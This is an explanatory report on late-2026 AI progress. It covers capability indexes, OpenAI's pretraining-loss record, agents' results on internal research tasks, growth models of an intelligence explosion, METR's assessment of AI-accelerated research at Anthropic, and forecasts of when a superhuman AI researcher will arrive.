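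### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids relying on a single collection of tasks. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, it combines 37 benchmarks. A plain average wouldn't work, because developers rarely test old and new models on the same benchmarks, and a score of 60% means something different on an easy test and a hard one. Epoch AI instead estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, so that this formula fits the known scores as well as possible:

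expected score = S(a × (C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability, and S is an S-shaped function that goes from 0 to 1. Suppose a 2023 model gets 40% on an easy test and nothing on a hard one, while a 2026 model gets 99% and 60%. Neither test shows how far apart the two models are. If a 2024 model gets 85% and 15%, its scores show how much harder the second test is, which helps put both tests on the same scale.

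The points have no inherent meaning, so they are easiest to interpret when converted to time. The best score has risen by 16.6 points a year on Epoch's recent trend. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, scored 154, with a margin of error from about 152 to 158. The width of that range is equivalent to a few months of progress.

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. METR's time horizons also began growing faster that year. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI looked for the acceleration in four measures and found none in the one based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and have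 no outside tools. One possible reason for the steady pace is that developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on such conditions. If so, anyone who extends an ECI trend is assuming that developers will keep improving models at the kinds of tasks benchmarks test.

### OpenAI's loss record

Pretraining loss can still show progress when benchmark scores are close to 100%. In November 2026, to support the proposal for shared limits on loss, Pachocki released loss figures that OpenAI had kept secret. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same body of OpenAI's own code, which none of the models had been trained on.

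*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of these figures, fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before then the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose by about 2% a year on the first line and 17% a year on the second. At the new rate, the loss falls further in nine months than it would in four years at the old rate. The ratio between the two rates depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is four to ten, according to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

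Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Loss began falling again with GPT-5.3, and the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large.

The Chinchilla scaling law does not predict this, because under it loss falls more and more slowly as compute grows steadily. Either OpenAI began using much more compute, or its methods got much better, or the measurement is misleading. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help to distinguish the first two explanations.

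### Why did the loss start falling faster?

AI itself may have helped. OpenAI's researchers now use coding agents all day, and they write more code and run more experiments than before. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of better training algorithms, discovered with AI's help, could come as early as 2027. The new slope could be the start of that burst. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also concluded that AI was speeding up research, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

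*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a less dramatic explanation. In gw's account, OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with computing power it hadn't been able to use before. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. That date is close to the bend in METR's plot. GPT-6.2 came five or six months later, enough time for one or two more large training runs. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but calls this the hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it.

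If the loss is falling steeply because of a backlog of research, it should soon go back to falling more slowly, since the backlog can only be used once. If AI is doing the research, better models should produce still better training methods, and the steep decline could continue or get steeper.

The bend could also be partly an artefact of measurement, a concern the philosopher Toby Ord has raised. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model's penalties over a file add up to 100. The loss per token is 2.0 if the tokenizer splits the file into 50 tokens, but 2.5 if it splits the file into 40 longer ones, even though the model predicts the file equally well. Without a correction, the change could hide real progress and make the early part of the record look too flat. But the change happened in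 2024, so it can't have caused a drop in 2026. OpenAI also acknowledges that its set of test code is small.

Measuring loss on code could also be a problem, since developers now train their models on more of it. Ivanov tested this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 models whose weights anyone can download. Their losses on code, on web pages and on a mixture of other text were strongly correlated, and Ivanov's results hardly changed when a different one was used. This makes code less likely to be the problem, although the test did not include OpenAI's models.

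On 4 December Anthropic released its own loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test data, so the levels aren't directly comparable. The contrast fits gw's account fairly well, because a developer that never got stuck would have no backlog to release. But gw's account doesn't explain why Anthropic's curve steepened at all, so AI help remains a possible cause.

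### Steady scores and a sudden drop in loss

If loss tracks intelligence, a sharp change in the slope of loss should show up in test scores. So far, METR has found no break in early 2026 in either the ECI or its own similar index, the METR Capability Index. A METR research note published on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, offers a possible explanation, though METR's notes get less review than its reports. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from producing more tokens, for instance by reasoning longer before they answer. The benchmarks behind both indexes let a model use as many tokens as are useful, so getting better at using tokens can raise scores while loss stays the same. The balance between these two kinds of progress has shifted over time at OpenAI.

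GPT-4o and o3 had similar pretraining losses, but o3 scored 149 on the ECI and GPT-4o scored 127. That 22-point gap equals 16 months of progress at the frontier, at 16.6 points a year. Kaplan describes similar gains at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability but barely changed the loss.

Ivanov estimated how large these other gains are by predicting each model's ECI score from its pretraining loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. The best downloadable reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, with a margin from 35 to 75%) came without any change in loss. If the same held for the leading companies, an agreed limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. However, the 19 models came out over only 18 months, and a company that had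 reached such a limit would have a strong reason to put more effort into other ways of improving its models.

Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

The trends so far come from tests, but OpenAI has also measured how its agents do on real work. Its *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) covers research tasks that staff delegated to coding agents. The agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on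 inference software, which runs finished models.

Someone who took benchmark trends at face value would have expected much more. By METR's curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 24 hours should complete 78% to 89% of three-hour tasks, as the curve's slope, k, ranges from 0.6 to 1.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses these data to make a general critique. Naam compares 80% time horizons extrapolated from benchmark-based ECI scores with those on internal work at OpenAI and Google. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours. OpenAI's central estimate for its own work is about 12 minutes and Google's is about nine, so the extrapolated figure is 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. When Naam compared the same models, the extrapolated horizons were still 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's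 internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

Naam thinks that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to grade the result, while real work is messy, even in computer science. METR's findings on rejected code changes and on judgment support this view. Task lengths are also measured differently, because an OpenAI researcher already knows the code and METR's testers don't. A job that takes the researcher two hours might take a newcomer eight, and METR would then count it as an eight-hour task. That would account for a factor of four, much less than 33.

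Naam's essay records three objections from critics, one of which is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure for this comparison. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from another scale, and it lies in the range where METR considers even direct measurements unreliable. But if the true figure were only a tenth as large, it would still be 13 times OpenAI's.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, in which case their data would understate what the best agents can do. Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing comparable figures. A lead at Anthropic could explain some of the 133-fold gap, which is based on the best models from any company, but not the 33-fold gap, where the models are the same.

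The last objection is that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible. Test designers try to remove broken tasks, but a researcher may well ask an agent to fix a fault in someone else's system, or to get a result that the data don't support. The 80% horizon is very sensitive to such tasks. If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, an agent that did everything else perfectly would only just reach 80%, and one that failed at a few short tasks would have an 80% horizon close to zero. The 46% success rate would change less, rising to 57.5% of the possible tasks. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the 33-fold gap, but agents would still fall well short of what the benchmark curve predicts on tasks of a few hours.

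In September, in an earlier post also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that can do some tasks of several days can still fail at more than half of those that take an afternoon. A company deciding how many people it needs to supervise its agents should look at those failures, but the rare long successes matter more to someone worried about the most damaging thing an agent could do.

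Naam's case is weaker on growth than on the current level, because it rests on a few months of data and people change what they delegate as agents get better. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were succeeding more often and handling increasingly complex tasks. If researchers keep delegating harder work, the success rate can stay flat while ability rises.

### How well forecasters have done

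Forecasters have often underestimated how well AI would score on tests. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach by June 2022. For MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected about 13%, but the best score was about 50%. For the exam covering 57 subjects, they expected about 57%, and models reached about 68%. However, progress at recognising deliberately distorted images was slower than they predicted.

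Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast that was too low despite having the long-run trend available. In January 2026 the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and predicted 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. Within weeks METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though Cotra doesn't take that number literally because its margin of error is wide. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explained why the January forecast already seemed much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours.

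Predictions that the trend would slow have also done poorly so far. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argued that the fast doubling since 2024 came from scaling up reinforcement learning, which started from a small share of computing budgets and would soon run out of room to grow. Its best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November shows no sign of this yet. The AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, erred in the other direction if Naam's comparison is fair, since its 80% horizon was 111 times the one OpenAI found in its own work.

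*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong analysis from December, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months in 2026, during a wave of results by AI. The previous record for a whole year was four. Extrapolating from the number of problems solved in earlier years would not have predicted this jump. The ECI showed no break in its trend over the same period, so a steady rise in general ability may have carried models past the level needed to solve many of these problems. Forecasting the wave would have required knowing that level.

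Many experts still think AI is decades away from being able to do every desk job. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of past predictions, said 2047. Most of the results in mathematics came after the survey, and the milestone is very demanding because AI has to succeed even in the occupation where it is weakest. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Both forecasts could be right, but only if AI took about two decades to go from replacing those researchers to outperforming professionals in every desk job.

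## Whether AI research done by AI speeds up progress

An AI that could replace the best human AI researchers could keep improving AI without them. The mathematician I. J. Good considered this possibility in 1965, in an argument quoted in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

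The argument gives a good reason to think that improvement could continue without people, but it doesn't show that each improvement would come sooner than the last. The second machine is a better designer than the first, but its job is harder because the first has already made the easiest improvements. Progress speeds up only if the machines' design ability grows faster than the difficulty of improving them further.

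### A growth model

Economists use a simple formula for this kind of problem. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute. A doubles when a better algorithm gives the same result with half the compute.

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

- The growth rate is the proportional increase in A per year.
- L is research effort.
- λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort makes software improve twice as fast.
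- β (beta) is how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once software is twice as good.
- c is a constant.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose that AI does all of it instead, on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in step with A, and the formula becomes:

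growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If β is 1, this gives:

| λ | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the eleventh doubling, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 1.5 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 6 months |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 24 months |

In the top row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years. Software can't improve without limit, so the formula must stop working before then. In the bottom row, software keeps improving, but ever more slowly. Full automation could still make progress much faster at first if the AI workforce did far more research than the people it replaced, but the speed-up would then fade.

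Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means the ratio λ/β is above one. Researchers usually estimate this ratio, which is the number of times software doubles when total research input doubles. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates by Epoch AI that range from 0.8 to 3.5 across several areas of AI, and a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Tom Houlden of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If β is 1, a ratio of 0.4 means that each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the last, while at 3.6 it takes about a sixth as long. The evidence is compatible with both a rapid slowdown and an extremely rapid acceleration. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software research alone would accelerate at about 50%, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

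### Three feedback loops

AI can also help to make more and better chips. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops and give rough estimates for each:

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, training data and ways of using models | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² times |
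| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better equipment for making them | Many months to make new chips in quantity | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, with robots | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10⁵ times, with energy captured on Earth |

The loops with longer delays are more likely to accelerate. In the past, each doubling of total research on computer hardware has led to about five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys, a much higher return than estimated for software. Davidson and colleagues think that software and chip technology together have about a 75% chance of accelerating, and all three loops together about 90%. AI progress could therefore stall after a burst of software improvements, then pick up again years later when new factories open.

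The delays also make a very sudden explosion unlikely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues consider this very unlikely, because training takes months and compute is limited. In the example with λ = 1.2, the doubling time for software would fall below three months after five doublings, about two years from the start. Developers could keep up that pace only by training new models faster or by improving existing ones, which takes much less time than training a new model.

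### Can researchers make up for a lack of chips?

The growth model leaves out experiments. An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to test it, which takes chips. Automating research gives a company much more labour but no more chips, so the extra researchers may have to wait for results.

More labour still helps, because researchers with more time can find bugs before an expensive run, choose experiments more carefully and stop the hopeless ones early. But results from small models often fail to carry over to large ones, so some questions need a large experiment however clever the researchers are.

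A standard formula from economics describes how well one input can replace another:

research output = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here L is labour, K is compute for experiments, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other. The halves give them equal importance at the start. If ρ is close to zero, the formula turns into √(L × K), which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. The more negative ρ is, the more the scarcer input holds back the other. With the amount of compute fixed, the formula gives:

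| ρ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| −0.5 | 2.3 times | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| −2 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times | 1.41 times |

In the bottom row, even a perfect automated researcher would make little difference. In the middle row, research could go a few times faster and then no faster until the company got more chips. It's hard to tell from small increases in labour which of the first two rows is right, because the two differ much only when labour has grown a lot.

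Experiments may also need to get bigger. Some algorithms show their advantage only in very large training runs. If most future improvements are of this kind, progress could slow when training compute stops growing, even with plenty of chips for small experiments.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the software loop has started comes from METR, which spent a little over eleven weeks examining Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the investigation. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, conducted about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

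The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. When METR analysed the benchmarks in other reasonable ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was only 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR judges that the pace has about doubled, but it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

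According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including Anthropic's newer, unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The released models alone could be explained by steady progress with a single jump at Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, but that explanation is hard to maintain once the unreleased models are included.

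METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR also found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR thinks AI cannot yet make very significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon.

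Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR says much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason to redact a training method, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgment on the most disputed figure, the 80%.

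Anthropic's redactions to its August risk report don't seem to have exaggerated how much AI was speeding up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

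A more serious limitation is that the finding covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing what to aim for. OpenAI's agents also fail at many of the tasks its researchers delegate to them. If the hard part of research is deciding what to try, a doubling on well-specified tasks could overstate how much closer AI is to doing research alone.

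### Cotra's inference from twofold to tenfold

If AI doubles a company's rate of progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra did not take part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

1. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. Training compute grows no faster than before, so algorithms have to supply all of the extra speed. If they used to provide half of the progress, they must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. If they used to provide two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
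2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, as in the Cobb-Douglas row above. Research output then rises with the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, companies kept up a steady pace by hiring more people and buying more chips. A faster pace makes ideas harder to find more quickly, while hiring continues at about the old rate, so AI has to add more labour each month just to keep progress at the new speed. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at about ten times.

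Cotra uses "a tenfold speed-up" to mean that AI helps as much as if every researcher at Anthropic could think, read, write and hold meetings ten times as fast, living through ten days for each day that passed outside. This would usually be a bigger gain than giving each researcher nine assistants, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. They have to explain things to each other and wait for each other's work.

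The tenfold figure is quite sensitive to the starting estimate. The table below repeats the first two steps, assuming that algorithms used to provide 60% of progress. In the second and third rows, AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration.

| Starting point | Overall pace due to AI | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress exactly doubles, all because of AI | 2.0 times | 2.7 times | 7.1 times |
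| METR's main estimate of 1.9 | 1.72 times | 2.2 times | 4.8 times |
| METR's estimate of 1.4, with all developers | 1.32 times | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |

On the lowest estimate, AI therefore makes researchers a little over twice as productive, before the adjustment for harder ideas. The assumption about experiments can raise this estimate. With the middle row of the earlier table (ρ = −0.5), algorithms improve 2.7 times as fast only if labour rises about twentyfold, and with ρ = −2 no amount of labour is enough.

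Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close to the calculation. But self-reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and cited research in which people had trouble judging their own gains from AI. In METR's own survey from May 2026, participants said AI made their work a median of three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People can truthfully report a large gain in speed even when the extra work they produce has little value.

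Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argued that, even after allowing for coding being only part of research, this implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and other people at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Kwa's estimate also covers an earlier period than Cotra's, so both could be right if AI's help increased quickly over the summer.

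Some well-informed researchers had expected far less. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but sped up overall AI progress by only 15 to 20%, because engineering is only part of research labour and progress also depends on other inputs. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt called even a fourfold speed-up of Anthropic's staff very unlikely, and said such a speed-up would make Greenblatt expect very powerful AI far sooner. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected an overall speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

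### Did Anthropic also add research compute?

METR ruled out the chips used for training as the cause of the speed-up. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) attributes much of it to the chips used for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, each can use more experiments, so Anthropic has a strong reason to buy proportionally more compute for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration when this increase in compute is included.

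Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, making software improve 2.7 times as fast takes about six times as much labour if research compute stays on its old path. If compute rises above that path in the same proportion as labour, each needs to be only 2.7 times as high, and Cotra's tenfold figure would be much too large.

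Tadepalli argues from Anthropic's incentives, so figures for how much research compute the company actually added would strengthen the argument. One could also say that AI indirectly caused the increase by making the extra chips worth buying. But the difference matters for forecasting, because an AI that improves itself on existing chips could speed up as fast as software allows, while one that needs a matching supply of new chips has to wait for factories to make them. If Tadepalli is right, governments could also slow the process by limiting research compute.

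### Google's evidence

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon, the new model that Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) accompanied, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and more investment by the organisation.

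Google's leaders have sounded more excited. 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a discussion released that same month in which Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company's AI development was accelerating and its models had begun to help build their successors. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) then reported that DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. In this interview, the term meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next ones. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process could run by itself.

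These statements are compatible, because AI can be a major source of progress without speeding it up. If ideas are getting harder to find, Google may need AI's help just to keep improving at its old rate. Kavukcuoglu also spoke after Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, most of them after DeepMind's measurement. But a company can release models more often without improving them any faster, for instance by selling several sizes of one system. A steady index is better evidence of how fast capabilities are improving than an executive's impression or the frequency of releases.

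Google's result still doesn't refute METR's. *My picture of the present in AI* had already guessed that DeepMind's speed-up was much lower than Anthropic's, because DeepMind's models were substantially worse at coding and machine-learning research. If AI speeds up research only once it is good enough at that work, the company with the best coding agents would see the effect first. But Anthropic could have sped up for reasons specific to the company, and one company's acceleration is a weak basis for a forecast about the whole industry.

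### What the speed-up implies about an intelligence explosion

AI may soon replace human AI researchers without causing an explosion in AI progress. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, treats these as separate questions in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). METR's findings strongly persuaded Davidson that full automation is closer, since AI seems to help more than expected and to be improving faster. To analyse what would happen after full automation, Davidson divides the software loop, in which AI improves AI software, into stages.

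In the first stage, more capable models provide more research labour. If METR is right, about two years' worth of ordinary progress on the index increased that labour by a very large amount. Davidson had expected a much smaller increase and now thinks this stage is much stronger.

The extra labour must then produce more total research despite the shortage of compute. Davidson has changed position only slightly on whether it can. A doubled pace of progress without faster growth in training compute is evidence against the most extreme view of the bottleneck, that extra labour barely helps. Davidson wrote in an earlier version of the article of having seen economists endorse such views. But the doubling is compatible with compute capping progress at several times today's pace, which Davidson finds more plausible. Tadepalli's objection weakens even the evidence against the extreme view, because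 if Anthropic greatly increased its compute for experiments, its progress doesn't show what labour can do without more chips.

Finally, more research has to produce more capable models. METR thinks causes other than AI contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, which suggests to Davidson that a given amount of research now achieves a bit more than before. In the growth model, this would mean a higher ratio of λ to β. People who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should raise their estimate of this ratio the most, unless they think hiring or experiment compute also grew faster. If more labour or chips didn't produce the extra progress, the research itself must have become more productive.

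Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way". That seems right, because the question is what happens when AI does all the research and compute stays fixed, and neither is true at Anthropic yet. One year of faster progress is also too short to show whether each doubling will take less time than the last.

### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

The AI Futures Project drew a bolder conclusion in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They calculate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which would put the world five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario. In their previous forecasts, made less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their computer model, which used co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November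 2026.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, which is roughly an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%, and his co-authors had expected it later. Now they all think it will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

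Several methods contributed to the new forecast:

| Method | Predicted arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
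| Keep only the runs of their computer model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is less reassuring because they share much of their evidence. Most of them depend on METR's assessment or on other data from Anthropic, so if Anthropic's speed-up is smaller than it looks, or has causes that will soon run out, most of these dates would move later together. Some of the methods are cautious, though, because they assume that automation won't speed up progress any further.

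The February date needs particular caution. Out of 1,000 simulated futures in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 40 would have a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. In most of those futures, research is automated very quickly, so they naturally reach a Superhuman AI Researcher soon afterwards. If the speed-up came from something the model leaves out, the futures that match it are the wrong ones to base a prediction on. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. They investigated why their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

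Forecasters should still take a surprise of this size seriously. If the true speed-up from AI is 1.7, a model that assigned it less than a 4% chance probably has something important wrong. But METR's range also includes a total speed-up of 1.3, only part of which would come from AI, and that would be much less surprising under the model. Davidson, using the same assessment, is less confident than Lifland and colleagues that progress will keep accelerating, mostly because compute could still become the bottleneck.

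## How fast AI can act through computers and networks

How fast AI can act through computers depends on how quickly one copy of a model works, how many copies run at once, and how quickly the copies share what they learn. Even if AI models stopped improving today, they could do far more work next year because there would be more chips to run copies on. A company with a million slow agents could check a million web pages in a few minutes, but the extra agents would be little help with a long proof in which each step depends on the last.

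### How fast one copy works

A language model writes one token at a time, and a token is about three quarters of an English word. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems, has a benchmark called AgentPerf that replays the work of real coding agents. It counts how many agents a computer system can run at once without any of them falling below a set speed. The chip company NVIDIA reports results at 20 and 60 tokens per second for each agent. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes that users expect at least 35. Adults typically read about 240 words a minute and type about 50, which gives this comparison:

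| Tokens per second | Words per minute | Compared with reading | Compared with typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 900 | 4 times as fast | 18 times as fast |
| 35 | 1,575 | 7 times as fast | 32 times as fast |
| 60 | 2,700 | 11 times as fast | 54 times as fast |

But models finish work less than 32 times as fast as people, partly because much of what they write is reasoning before the answer. At 35 tokens per second, a model takes about 20 minutes to write 40,000 tokens of reasoning and a 750-word answer. Agents also have to wait for the programs they run. These delays help explain why METR found agents only several times faster than people at the tasks the agents can do.

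Reading is much faster, because a model can process all the words of a document in parallel. Epoch AI estimates that, in theory, a rack of 72 chips needs about a millisecond of arithmetic to process 8,000 tokens, which would take a person 25 minutes to read.

Operators can also run more conversations at once by letting each one go more slowly. To write a token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory (500 gigabytes in Epoch AI's example). They save time by using each reading to write a token for hundreds of conversations. Adding conversations increases the rack's total output until there are about 870. Beyond that, total output stays the same and each extra conversation slows down the others. Fast output therefore costs more per token.

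### How many copies can run

The number of copies depends on the supply of chips:

copies running at once = number of chips × copies per chip

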